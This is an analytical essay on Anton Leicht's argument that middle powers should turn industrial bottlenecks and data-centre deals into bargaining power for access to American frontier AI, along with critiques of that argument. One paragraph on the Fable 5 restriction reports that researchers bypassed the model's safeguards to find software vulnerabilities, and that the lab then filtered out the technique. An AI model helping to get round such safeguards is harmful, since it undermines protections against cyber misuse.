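# Anton Leicht's AI strategy for middle powers

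## Why Leicht expects countries without frontier AI to lose power

Anton Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and writes *Threading the Needle*, a newsletter on the politics of AI. He previously worked in parliament, government and public affairs in Germany and the EU, according to his Carnegie profile, *Anton Leicht*. Since January 2025 he has argued that advanced economies other than the US and China risk losing wealth and sovereignty as AI advances, and that they should therefore make their industries indispensable to AI instead of racing to build the best models themselves.

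Leicht calls such countries middle powers. In *The Awareness Gap* (2025), he defines them as advanced economies with no strong independent standing in AI. He uses the G20 without the US and China as a rough proxy, with the UK as first among equals, but also counts the United Arab Emirates, which is not in the G20.

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. Companies that build it, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They need enormous amounts of compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from the AI research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, and that five American companies owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Europe has roughly 5%, according to the *Compute Forecast* (2026) that accompanies Europe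 2031, a scenario by European researchers and investors. Germany, Japan and France once led in high-performance computing, but Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* shows they had only marginal roles in AI clusters by May 2025.

Leicht thinks the concentration is self-reinforcing. Middle powers have always had less capital and fewer top researchers in one place. Now the leading labs also use their models to build better models, spend their revenue on more compute, and learn from the data their users generate.

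### Risks without benefits

Leicht explains most fully why he expects countries without frontier AI to lose power in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. His argument depends on three premises borrowed from people in San Francisco who fear that AI will create a permanent underclass. These are that AI progress continues, American developers take most of the gains, and the best AI comes to decide economic and strategic contests. Not everyone accepts these premises. CSDS's *The AI Storm* (2026), a policy brief from a research centre in Brussels, points to growing uncertainty over the AI industry's finances and political support, and suggests that Europe's economic model could be an advantage in handling the disruption.

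Leicht argues that if the premises hold, Americans have more protection than they think. Their government can tax the labs, suppress automation or stop development, so the companies have good reason to placate voters. AI revenue adds to the American tax base, and displaced workers can look for new jobs within one large, well-connected economy. Voters in Japan or Italy have none of these protections, because no frontier lab answers to their governments.

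Countries without frontier AI still face its harms. Criminals anywhere can use AI tools, exporters face rivals who produce more cheaply, and local service firms have to compete with AI-based substitutes. The benefits depend on access, which the labs and Washington have reasons to limit, because competitors copy models by training on their outputs, some customers misuse them, and there may not be enough compute to serve everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a short list of organisations, at first all American. By late May, Leicht writes, a handful of US firms officially had a two-month head start, which they had reportedly used only to harden themselves against cyberattacks. The episode is good evidence that access can depend on nationality, but it does not yet show economic damage.

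The loss of benefits would hurt tax revenue most. Governments need money to support displaced workers, and most rich countries raise much of it from taxes on labour. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, Leicht guessed that a government loses half or more of the tax on any revenue that moves from wages to capital and AI agents. The US has the same problem but can tax the labs at home, while other countries would have to buy any stake they wanted in them.

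Leicht sees ways to ease the problem. Firms that run on AI agents need data centres, which are harder to move than a registered address, so a higher corporate income tax with a minimum rate agreed among allies could capture some of the gains. A broad consumption tax would also cover spending on foreign AI services. Leicht concedes that it would work elegantly, but objects that voters would hate to see it on their takeaway orders. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from domestic politics rather than from where the labs are.

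### How a lead of a few months could compound

Much of the diagnosis depends on whether a short delay matters. Leicht concedes that it may not in the near term. If American firms discover a new material a few months before European ones, but both then need 24 months to manufacture a product, the head start is worth little.

He expects this to change as factories automate. A firm with the better model designs a component, builds it, measures how it performs and returns the data to the model, which proposes the next version. The faster each cycle runs, the more cycles the firm can complete during a lead of a few months, and it may also be able to patent discoveries before anyone else reaches them. AI development is similar, since a lab can use its best model internally while stopping competitors from using it to develop their own.

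If productivity grows by a fraction *g* each year, a country that stays *L* years ahead is always (1 + *g*)^*L* times as productive as its follower. With a lead of four months and growth of 10% a year, the leader stays about 3% more productive. If productivity doubles every year, the same lead makes it about 26% more productive. A fixed delay therefore does not compound in relative terms, and the advantage widens only if progress speeds up or the delay lengthens. Leicht expects both, and the second expectation depends on whether open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fall further behind the frontier.

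The argument does not need that assumption for activities in which one side's AI competes directly with the other's, such as cyberattack and defence, financial trading or the sale of services at scale. Leicht points out that no fixed level of quality is good enough in these cases. For example, a bank with last year's defences is vulnerable to attackers with this year's tools.

### The awareness gap

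Middle powers could prepare for all this, but in 2025 Leicht saw few signs that they were. He attributes this to what he calls the awareness gap: their governments underestimate the speed and scope of AI progress, so they fail to ask for what they will need.

His main example is the Biden administration's diffusion framework, a set of export rules that sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips countries in the lower tiers could buy. The rules put India in the second tier, which threatened any plan to expand its computing infrastructure. They also split the EU between tiers, which endangered joint projects between member states in different tiers. Leicht expected outrage or at least negotiation. By his account, officials handled the matter at fairly low levels and there was little public reaction.

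The UAE, by contrast, saw that it had the money to buy chips and the energy to run them, and negotiated an export deal that the framework would have forbidden. That deal was the immediate reason the Trump administration then rescinded the framework. Leicht called this the only semi-public feat of serious AI geopolitics by a middle power to date.

Silence is weak evidence of ignorance, because a government that lobbied Washington privately would have looked much the same from outside. Leicht's other observations are more useful. European policymakers told him that visits from lab executives had made them more suspicious of claims about AI, because the executives had something to sell. He also doubted that any single shock would alert governments to the problem, since falling behind a little more each year rarely makes news.

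Official language has become more urgent since then. In September 2026 a coalition that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). It aims for 15% of global AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year...* (2026). In late November an EU envoy gave a slightly longer deadline of 12 to 18 months, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). In 2025 Leicht advised ignoring announcements and looking at what countries build. Europe's position has worsened by that measure. The Europe 2031 forecast puts its share of world compute at about 5%, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025.

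Leicht describes three ways neglect could lead to instability. One is dependence on China. If a government has secured neither chips nor access to models by the time the need becomes obvious, China may offer to install AI infrastructure quickly, on terms that lock the country in. He compares this to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme for building infrastructure abroad, in which countries with urgent needs accepted ruinous conditions.

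Countries with nothing to gain from AI might also try to slow it down, for instance by withholding the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML, or by regulating so heavily that the labs earn less abroad and attract less investment. Desperate states might even resort to sabotage. Obstruction requires a country to hold something the labs need, and Leicht would rather see governments use those same assets as bottlenecks to bargain with.

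The last path is the collapse of welfare systems. A country could lose the jobs that are easiest to automate and move abroad while its own firms barely adopt AI. It would then have less revenue to support the unemployed and no productivity gains to make up for the loss. Leicht fears the consequences of influential countries declining so quickly, and cites the Weimar Republic.

### Growing richer while losing power

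In the welfare scenario, people end up poorer than before. Leicht's more distinctive claim is that a country can lose power even while it gets richer, a condition he calls the permanent periphery. Incomes rise, medicine improves, and some sectors still export, but the country grows so much more slowly than the leaders that it loses any say over what they do.

Tom Reed, who hosted the 80,000 Hours interview, objected to Leicht that Europeans could benefit from American AI. If AI mainly improves cybersecurity and research, they will be able to buy better and cheaper products from American firms, and their purchasing power will probably go up.

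Leicht agreed that lacking frontier AI would not be catastrophic in the near term, and that growth and innovation in an open market usually benefit everyone at first. He worried about what he called relative disempowerment, the loss of any ability to resist a stronger state's demands. European economies would come to rely on American models as an input and on the goods those models help produce. Europe would have things to sell in return, but the US could cut off the trade with much less harm to itself. At the extreme, he said, the US might want a country's land, a military base or a natural resource, and the country could do very little about it.

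A made-up example shows how one kind of loss can happen without the other. Two economies each start at size 100. Over ten years, one grows by 1.6% a year and the other grows faster. The lowest pair of rates comes from the fictional 2028 in *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026). The others are arbitrary, and none of the rates is a forecast.

| Growth of the faster economy | Its size after ten years | Size of the slower economy | Slower economy relative to the faster |
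|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 145 | 117 | 81% |
| 5% | 163 | 117 | 72% |
| 10% | 259 | 117 | 45% |

The slower economy grows by 17% in every row, and its citizens may feel fine, but its relative position depends on how fast its rival grows. If the rival grows at 3.8% a year, the slower economy would take more than thirty years to fall to half the rival's size. At 10%, it would take less than nine.

However, a country can remain sovereign beside a much larger economy, as Canada has long done beside the United States, whose economy is roughly ten times as large. Slow growth makes a country weaker, but relying on an input that one foreign government can switch off would make it obedient. Reed's objection therefore works well against the economic half of Leicht's argument, but much less well against the half about dependence.

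### Europe 2031 and Caudron's reply

Europe 2031, published on 11 June 2026, presents a very similar diagnosis as a story. A young official in the European Commission spends years trying and failing to make her superiors take AI seriously. In April 2029 the US starts to ration the use of frontier models by country, roughly halving European customers' access. By late 2030 French corporate tax revenue has dropped, interest takes up 12% of the French budget, and markets doubt that the eurozone will hold together. The scenario is not independent support for Leicht, since its *About* (2026) page thanks him for strategic input that "heavily shaped the final storyline".

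In the scenario by Juijn and colleagues, Europe falls behind well before anyone denies it the best AI. In August 2028, before the rationing, the European economy is growing by 1.6% and the American one by 3.8%, although Europeans have access to largely the same models. Juijn and colleagues say the gap arises because American firms and investors collect the profits, Europe adopts AI more slowly, and European companies take years to reorganise around it while American ones take months.

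Jo Caudron, who writes and advises companies on technology and geopolitics, bases his answer on adoption. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* (2026), he argues that a gap in what models can do is not a gap in how useful they are. Someone reorganising transport in Paris needs cargo bikes and good trams, not a Ferrari. He thinks last year's model or an open-weight one can do most of the work in companies and governments. He wants Europe to stop competing to build the most powerful model and compete instead on how widely and how well people use AI. He argues that building more data centres around American chips and models would only deepen Europe's dependence, because American law applies to American systems wherever they are. On domination, he holds that no superpower could use AI as an economic or military weapon without bringing down the world order.

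Part of this criticism is misdirected, because Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) concedes that Europe is unlikely to compete in large language models and recommends labour reform to speed up adoption. The remaining dispute is whether a country also needs secure access to the newest models. Caudron's point about superweapons does not remove the worry about access, since Leicht's argument requires only milder pressure, such as a delayed release or a smaller allocation.

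Caudron is probably right about everyday office work, and Leicht about contests where a model must match the opponent's to be good enough. Benchmark scores don't show how much of an economy depends on such contests. A better test would be to give similar firms either the newest model or one that is six or twelve months older, then compare their output and profits. Small differences outside a few contested sectors would support Caudron's view. It would also help to compare growth rates in countries with equal access to models but different rates of adoption. If most of the divergence follows adoption, governments should work on labour markets and management before they give up much for access. Restricted releases offer the most direct evidence. If European companies suffered more successful cyberattacks than their American peers during the weeks when only Americans had Mythos, even a two-month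 delay does measurable harm.

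## Industry as a source of bargaining power

A country without frontier AI may still own things that frontier labs need. Leicht built his strategy on this idea in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, published in January 2025. He advised governments to stay out of a race they can't win, and to buy only enough compute to run trained models at home for essential uses. He wanted them to put their main effort into a "bottleneck", his term for a part of the economy outside AI that limits how far AI progress turns into real-world results.

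Bottlenecks gain value as intelligence gets cheaper. If AI can propose a thousand promising cancer drugs in a week, the scarce resources become the clinics that can test them and the plants that can make them. Leicht gave the cancer drug example in his interview with 80,000 Hours, and said that Europe, South Korea and Japan are good at occupying such bottlenecks.

Leicht wants a bottleneck to serve a commercial purpose and a strategic one. Commercially, it gives AI companies profitable customers, so serving the country is worth the cost of adapting products and complying with local law. It also secures a lasting share of the growth, which buying cheap AI does not. Leicht compares this to weavers who prospered from cheap machine-made yarn only until the power loom arrived. The strategic purpose matters if governments start to guard the best models as military assets, because profit alone would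 no longer persuade the US to share them. An ally would then have to offer something the US government wanted for its own security.

### Four kinds of bottleneck

Leicht's candidates differ a good deal in how much power they confer.

| Bottleneck | Why AI progress depends on it | Countries Leicht names |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply chain, from raw materials to lithography | Labs need chips to train and run models | Netherlands, Taiwan |
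| Privileged data, especially industrial and strategic | Developers cannot collect it from the internet | Israel, Singapore |
| Robotics | AI needs machines to act in the physical world | South Korea, Japan |
| Industrial capacity | Someone has to make what AI designs | Germany, Japan; to a lesser extent Italy and India |

The Netherlands has one of the strongest bargaining positions. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips, and no rival could replace it quickly. General factory capacity gives a country less power, because a buyer who loses a German supplier may find a Japanese or Italian one. Even ASML is exposed to American law, since it makes the light source for these machines in San Diego.

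Hosting an industry's headquarters or production does not by itself give a government control over that industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and compares what countries have with what their policies mention. Companies headquartered in Switzerland account for nine positions in the chain, but production on Swiss soil accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory. The report also finds that national policies tend to name finished products, such as language models, and to omit materials, packaging and networking hardware. Some governments may therefore hold bottlenecks they have never thought of using.

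Leicht also thinks the plan would be easier to sell than the alternatives. Politicians can present it as support for industries the country is already proud of, and it would please powerful firms and protect workers who might otherwise lose out. If AI disappoints, the country still ends up with better factories. He may be too optimistic about the workers, since the plan calls for much more automation. And because the plan supports familiar industries, a government could use it to put an AI label on subsidies it wanted to pay anyway.

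### How allies reduce the lead the US needs

Leicht thinks AI will more realistically make existing factories, laboratories and armies more productive, and he doubts that either superpower will win by building a superintelligence that does something decisive overnight. On this view, the US can gain on China by improving its AI or by enlarging the industrial, scientific and military base that uses it. Allies can help enlarge that base, which is why Leicht thinks they have strategic leverage.

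Suppose a country's total output is its industrial capacity multiplied by the factor by which AI raises its output. For the US to match China's output, its AI multiplier must equal China's multiplied by the ratio of Chinese to US industrial capacity.

The table below sets manufacturing capacity at 100 for China, 60 for the United States, and 18 each for Germany and Japan. These are illustrative round numbers, roughly in proportion to manufacturing output in the early 2020s. The last column assumes that the multiplier grows by 50% a year on both sides.

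| Industrial base on the American side | Capacity (China = 100) | Multiplier the US needs, relative to China's | Technical lead this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | 60 | 1.67 | 15 months |
| US and Germany | 78 | 1.28 | 7 months |
| US, Germany and Japan | 96 | 1.04 | 1 month |

Leicht asks whether an American official would bet everything on a three-month advantage. In this example, three months would be far too little for the US alone but more than enough with both allies.

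The calculation assumes that a dollar of cars counts the same as a dollar of missiles, that AI helps every factory equally, and that China has no allies. It also assumes that the allies make their whole industrial base available to the US, which is unlikely. If only half of German and Japanese output served American purposes, the US would need a lead of seven months again. Some of that output depends on China. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a Chinese "chokehold" over critical raw materials and components such as magnets and batteries, which go into robots and vehicles. In a conflict, allied factories might lose these supplies when the US most needed their output.

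A single ally also has less leverage than the table suggests. Once enough countries have joined, the US can do without any one of them, unless that country makes something nobody else can. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that middle powers pool their leverage and negotiate together for frontier access. That would stop Washington from playing them off against each other, but only while the coalition held.

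Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, have made similar arguments from the American side. *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance* (Kim, 2026) presents South Korea as a link between American models and their real-world use. *Why the United States Needs Europe* (Bosticco, 2026) calls Europe a coproducer of American technology and urges Washington to offer allies a stake instead of exploiting their dependence. This advice suggests that the allies' contribution does not already protect them from exploitation.

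### What Germany would have to do

Germany is a natural test of the plan because it has a large industrial base and no frontier lab. Leicht suggests that Germany automate its factories further, supply enough energy to expand production quickly, and remove legal limits on using its existing industrial data. German firms would then buy AI at market prices and apply it to these factories, energy supplies and data.

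Leicht wants production automated enough that a firm can test an AI's proposals quickly, and digitised enough that measurements reach the model in real time. An imaginary pump maker might need one week to design a new part and eleven weeks to retool, build and test it. A model that designs the part instantly shortens the cycle by only a twelfth. If the firm also cuts the other eleven weeks to three, using production lines it can rearrange quickly and sensors that record wear, it can run four times as many cycles a year. It will still need skilled staff to judge which proposals are safe to try. Most of the gain comes from changing the factory, which is why Leicht tells governments to spend on industry before AI.

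Germany has some of what it needs to gain bargaining power from its industry. Forsdick (2026) reports in *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?* that Siemens is betting heavily on industrial AI and that European manufacturers have data that could give them an edge. In February 2026 Deutsche Telekom opened the Industrial AI Cloud, a data centre in Munich, to reduce Germany's reliance on American computing providers. According to DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026), planning and construction took six months instead of the usual 12 to 24.

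The Munich centre fits Leicht's advice to secure some inference at home, and it shows that Germany can build quickly. But it does not make a factory in Stuttgart easier to retool, and expensive energy will hold back any rapid expansion of production. Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* puts European energy costs at two to three times the American level.

A government that wants to use its industry as a source of bargaining power also has to watch who buys its companies. In a takeover that began in 2016, the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought Kuka, one of Germany's best-known robot makers. The German government can screen such purchases, and Leicht's strategy gives it a reason to treat industrial data and know-how as strategic assets when it does. However, owners get a lower price when fewer buyers are allowed to bid. Screening also doesn't stop a German-owned firm from giving away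 its knowledge by contract.

### From buying AI to building with the labs

In *When Should Nations Sell Their Data?* (October 2025), Leicht discusses the sale of knowledge by service economies such as Singapore and the UK, where AI may displace office workers before factory workers. Firms in these countries hold records of how skilled people do their jobs, which developers can use to train AI agents. Leicht argues that governments should treat these records as a national asset, because the country paid for the education and training behind them.

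Leicht sees a problem with leaving data sales to companies. If one consultancy sells its data, its competitors' data loses value, so each has a reason to sell first and cheaply. He wants governments to coordinate the sales and make sure the proceeds go into something lasting, such as compute or a stake in the resulting agents. Timing also matters, because developers will pay little before they need the data or after they have found a substitute.

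In December 2025 the US government launched Pax Silica, which provides a diplomatic framework for the industrial version of Leicht's plan. It offers allies access to American AI in exchange for access to their semiconductor manufacturing, minerals and advanced production. The initiative began with eight partners, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and has since grown to 25 countries, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity*. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* finds that it creates a hierarchy among America's partners.

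In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht welcomes the change because he thinks an alliance in which each side needs something from the other will survive changes of government better than one based on shared values. But he considers it a bad sign that the US had recently halted its side of a technology deal with the UK, apparently to win concessions on unrelated trade and foreign policy issues. He expects such deals to get harder as the stakes rise, since voters who ignore an agreement covering 1% of GDP will not ignore one covering 20%.

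Leicht emphasizes adoption in *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), a Carnegie paper co-written with Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI. They argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This brings Leicht closer to Caudron, although Caudron sees less need for the newest models.

By mid-2026 Leicht was describing the goal as allied integration, a division of labour in which the US builds frontier models and its allies supply industry, components and data centres. He told 80,000 Hours that American labs want to partner with older industries for their money and data, and because the labs cannot deliver what they have promised without industry.

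He took this further in *Alliance Engine*, an essay from autumn 2026. *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, by the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), gives a hostile but detailed account of it. Leicht had long been sceptical of European talk about industrial AI, but now accepts that it has some merit. By her account, he wants governments to push industrial firms into joint ventures with American labs, subsidise these ventures, and relax the rules on industrial data. He expects the arrangement to bind both sides closely enough that neither can expropriate the other.

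### Who keeps the margin

Caffarra agrees that Europe's industrial data and expertise are valuable and that AI can make them more so, but she objects to letting American companies supply and run the AI. In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she points out that to be useful inside a company, a model would need access to designs, trade secrets, customer contracts, prices, margins and internal correspondence, and would process them on an American cloud provider's computers. She sees no good reason to believe the information would stay in Europe.

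Her economic argument would hold even if it did. The gains from a partnership go mainly to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on what each side could get by walking away. A manufacturer that has rebuilt its operations around one lab's model can no longer walk away. The original contract offers little protection, because circumstances change and contracts are rarely enforceable over long periods.

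A standard bargaining model illustrates the objection. Suppose a factory and a lab can earn 100 together, and each receives what it could earn without the other plus half of what is left. At first, the factory could earn 40 alone and the lab 20. They split the remaining 40 evenly, so the factory gets 60 and the lab 40. After some years of integration, the factory could earn only 10 without the lab, while the lab could take what it has learned to a competitor and earn 50. The remainder is still 40, so the factory now gets 30 and the lab 70. The partnership still earns 100 and the lab has broken no promise, but the factory gets less than the 40 it could have earned by staying out.

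Caffarra thinks Europe has already been through this with digital platforms. European businesses built on American search engines and app stores because the platforms supposedly needed them too. But there were two app stores and about two million apps, and the app makers had little power over the terms. Germany's thousands of industrial firms would be in much the same position when dealing with a handful of frontier labs.

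Leicht's answer is mutual dependence, since a lab that relies on European factories would lose money if it mistreated them. That is true, but it protects the factories only if the lab would lose enough to deter it. Leicht has conceded that if the US cut off trade with Europe, it would suffer much less than Europe would. His argument about data sales also supports Caffarra. If consultancies will undercut one another to sell first, machine makers may do the same, and a subsidy for joint ventures would encourage them.

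Caffarra's objection applies much less to the 2025 roadmap, in which firms bought AI at market prices, because a manufacturer that can switch between several labs still has alternatives. In the example above, if the lab's alternative rose to 50 but the factory could still earn 40 without its current partner, the factory would get 45 instead of 30. Silicon Continent suggests that value may go to the businesses that implement AI rather than those that build the models, and compares Europe today with Germany and America in the 19th century, when they were adopting British technology. That outcome is plausible if models remain close substitutes, but firms would give it up by entering exclusive joint ventures.

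A firm can make it easier to switch models by storing its data in a form that any model could use and regularly testing a second model. Countries may also benefit from working together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful say over the technology they use. Caffarra would go further and have Europe build its own computing infrastructure. She also notes that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have narrowed the gap with the frontier and are spreading among European users. These models improve a factory's bargaining position even if it never installs one, provided they are good enough to make its threat to switch believable.

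### Whether the US could rebuild the industry at home

Good contracts and a choice of suppliers won't help middle powers much if American firms learn to make the same products. Leicht dismissed this danger fairly quickly in 2025. He wrote that AI would improve American industry too, but that comparative advantage should still leave room for allies, especially while both superpowers concentrated on AI. Comparative advantage is weak protection here because, although it implies that two countries can gain from trade even when one is better at making everything, it doesn't determine whether the weaker one will get good terms.

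By December he took the threat more seriously. In *Forging a Pax Silica* he pointed out that the US was trying to bring home the same capabilities it sought from its allies. An ally that expects American demand to disappear will not invest in more capacity. It may also fear that close cooperation will teach American firms how to replace it. He warned that the Netherlands would give up its advantage if ASML helped the US manufacture the company's most advanced machines at scale. European machinery makers have already experienced something similar in China, where local companies learned to make the equipment they had once imported.

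Both superpowers are building up their own industrial capacity. According to Fortune (2026), the American Genesis Project aims to strengthen the US in the industrial and scientific fields where Europe is strong, while China invests in everything from chips to automated factories. AI could speed up this work, which undermines the multiplier argument because the calculation above held industrial capacity fixed. If AI helps the US build factories quickly, allied factories lose value just as American AI improves.

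How long a bottleneck lasts therefore depends on what it is. The US cannot move another country's mineral deposits, and it would struggle to reproduce ASML's network of specialised suppliers. Ordinary assembly plants are much easier to copy, although those in the US already compete with the AI boom for capital and skilled people. German industry includes both easily copied and hard-to-copy businesses, so its total output is a poor measure of its bargaining power.

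Leicht advises countries to negotiate early, because terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. But if Caffarra is right about contracts, an early deal will not hold once the US needs the ally less. Countries would then do better to ask for things that are hard to take back, such as shares in the joint ventures, or factories and trained workers that would still be useful with another supplier's model.

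## Buying frontier AI or building it

Leicht's industrial plan works only if a country's factories can get frontier models. In *Import Imperatives* (February 2026), Leicht argues that middle powers should buy these models from American labs under agreements that governments negotiate, and keep a modest ability to run weaker models themselves.

Leicht concedes that a country doesn't need the best AI for everything, just as a company doesn't need a genius in every job. Traders and cyber defenders are the first to feel pressure to match a rival's AI, but he expects that pressure to spread to other industries as margins get thinner. His least familiar argument is that if companies and citizens use AI to write regulatory filings and lawsuits, officials with weaker tools may be unable to process them all. He presents these outcomes as fairly likely, not certain.

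Leicht worries most about governments that recognize the problem and respond by funding a national champion, such as Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada. These companies are mostly fast followers, which reproduce frontier advances some months later at lower cost. A government that has put a few hundred million into one can answer every warning by saying that its AI project is working on the problem. It may also push government agencies and domestic companies to buy the champion's inferior product. He would give such companies limited support, provided it doesn't get in the way of importing frontier AI.

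### Three ways a supplier can fail

Most countries now get foreign AI by downloading open-weight models, paying per use through a developer's interface, or buying consumer subscriptions. Leicht considers all of these unreliable. Developers can stop publishing weights, and young companies change their prices and products all the time. He distinguishes three risks because a remedy for one may not reduce another.

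| Risk | What the supplier does | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Price gouging | Raises prices or withholds the full-strength version | Software that lets users swap models, and data centre deals that don't tie the country to one lab |
| Squeezed supply | Diverts scarce chips to training or to customers at home | Inference from several countries and companies, plus some domestic compute |
| Cut-off | Ends access altogether | Secure domestic systems for national security, and a weaker developer in an allied country as a fallback |

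A second American supplier protects a country from price gouging, but not from a US government order that binds both suppliers. Supply shortages are hard to prevent because every answer from a model uses computing power, and nobody can stockpile answers. Leicht doesn't think a country can insure itself fully against a cut-off. He argues that a country that ran its whole economy on its own models in peacetime would go broke before an emergency came.

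### Trading data centres for access

Compute-for-access is his main proposal for making a supplier keep its promises. As he described it to 80,000 Hours, a country offers a lab something it badly needs, such as a gigawatt of data centre capacity within one to two years. In return, the lab guarantees in writing that any model it sells in the US will also be sold in the host country.

In *Cut Off*, an essay from May 2026, Leicht adds that the host can penalize a lab that breaks its promise by cutting off the data center's electricity. The investors would then own expensive chips they couldn't run. If Washington tries to restrict access, the labs and Nvidia, which makes most of their chips, have a reason to lobby for an exemption for their hosts. Leicht would therefore rather sign with labs than with the US government, which tends to bring unrelated disputes into technology deals.

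Hosts probably gain more from offering speed than from offering cheap power. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), doubling the electricity price costs an American data centre less than a one-year delay does. A country with quick permits and a spare grid connection can therefore bargain even if its power is expensive.

The penalty weakens over time. Leicht's estimates elsewhere imply that a gigawatt of capacity costs roughly $50 billion. If that investment loses its value evenly over five years, the owners have $40 billion at stake after one year but only $10 billion after four. The host has to keep attracting new chips, or the lab will eventually be able to leave at little cost.

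Leicht also wants labs to keep some of their staff and intellectual property abroad, not just data centres. In March 2026, after the Pentagon moved to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, some Europeans hoped to persuade the whole company to move to Europe. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht calls this unrealistic. Anthropic had about a million chips of one type coming online at a single Amazon project, while all of Europe's public supercomputers had roughly 57,000 AI chips between them. It also wanted to list its shares in New York before OpenAI did. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* adds a legal obstacle, since the US executive could use existing export controls to stop a lab from leaving. Leicht would settle for part of a lab's staff, intellectual property and computing, because each means more would be lost if a contract were broken.

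Britain and Norway have come closest to trying this, and neither example is encouraging. The UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025 covered joint research and AI exports, and American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. Leicht thought much of it pointed in the right direction. That December the US brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI later backed out of its part of the data centre plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Talks have since resumed, but *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) described the revival as partial as of late October, with disputes over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules still stalled. In Norway, OpenAI withdrew from part of its Stargate data centre project, and by June 2026 Leicht was describing it as a Microsoft development.

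Neither deal guaranteed access parity, so they don't test the full mechanism, but they do show a weakness in its early stage. OpenAI could leave because it had not yet sunk its money into the sites, and a host can threaten to cut the power only once a site is running. A careful government would ask for a deposit, or release land and grid capacity in stages as the lab invests.

### The Fable restriction

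In *Cut Off*, Leicht predicted that fears of misuse and copying, together with a shortage of compute, would soon make access to frontier AI scarce. He argued that greater efficiency would not end the shortage, because it makes last year's capabilities cheap while the newest ones keep getting more expensive. Once American officials had a say over releases for security reasons, they might also use it to win trade disputes. He expected new models to go first to US security agencies, then to trusted firms, most of them American, and to everyone else months later.

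On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Some reports, including Kaufmann's *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (2026), said that Anthropic would deny access to foreign users, which describes the order but not its effect.

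Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the restriction ended. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but the company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the US government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable went back on sale worldwide the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), which includes material from AFP and Reuters, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

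Leicht told 80,000 Hours during the shutdown that Fable was a "red herring" on access parity, because Americans had lost the model too. He is right about the contract, but Americans lost both models only because Anthropic could not identify its American users. Mythos 5 came back to American organisations first. If labs get better at checking nationality, the next order could spare American customers, and fewer Americans would then complain about it.

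The episode partly supports the idea that labs will lobby for access. Anthropic objected publicly, worked with officials throughout, and had its models back on the market in 19 days. But it succeeded by changing its safeguards, and it had obeyed the original order the same day, even though that meant withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. A lab willing to do that would also comply if it stood to lose a data centre in Wales. Compute-for-access can give a lab reasons to push for a shorter or narrower restriction, but it cannot stop Washington from imposing one.

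Tom Reed, the interviewer, mentioned a report in *Wired* that the government had acted partly because Anthropic gave Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company with alleged ties to China. Leicht replied that countries wanting the most sensitive models would have to meet American security standards, including limits on their companies' ties to China.

### The case for building

Many European politicians thought the shutdown settled whether to buy frontier AI or build it. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it, according to Fortune (2026). The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to team up with countries such as Canada, Australia and the UK.

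Cyron and Jitsev, two researchers at Germany's Helmholtz Association, a network of public research centres, make a more detailed argument in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open, frontier models*. They point out that developers decide with each release whether to publish the weights. No one has shown that users can adapt an older open model to match the next generation, so a country that loses access can't simply improve the models it already has. They also argue that a government cannot properly assess a model it plans to use throughout its administration without knowing the training data and methods, which are very hard to infer from the weights. Countries that build models also help decide what the next generation will look like.

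These are good reasons to want people who know how to train large models, and import deals would not provide those people. It's less clear that they are reasons to build a frontier model, since a team could learn a lot about how training shapes behaviour from a model a year behind the best.

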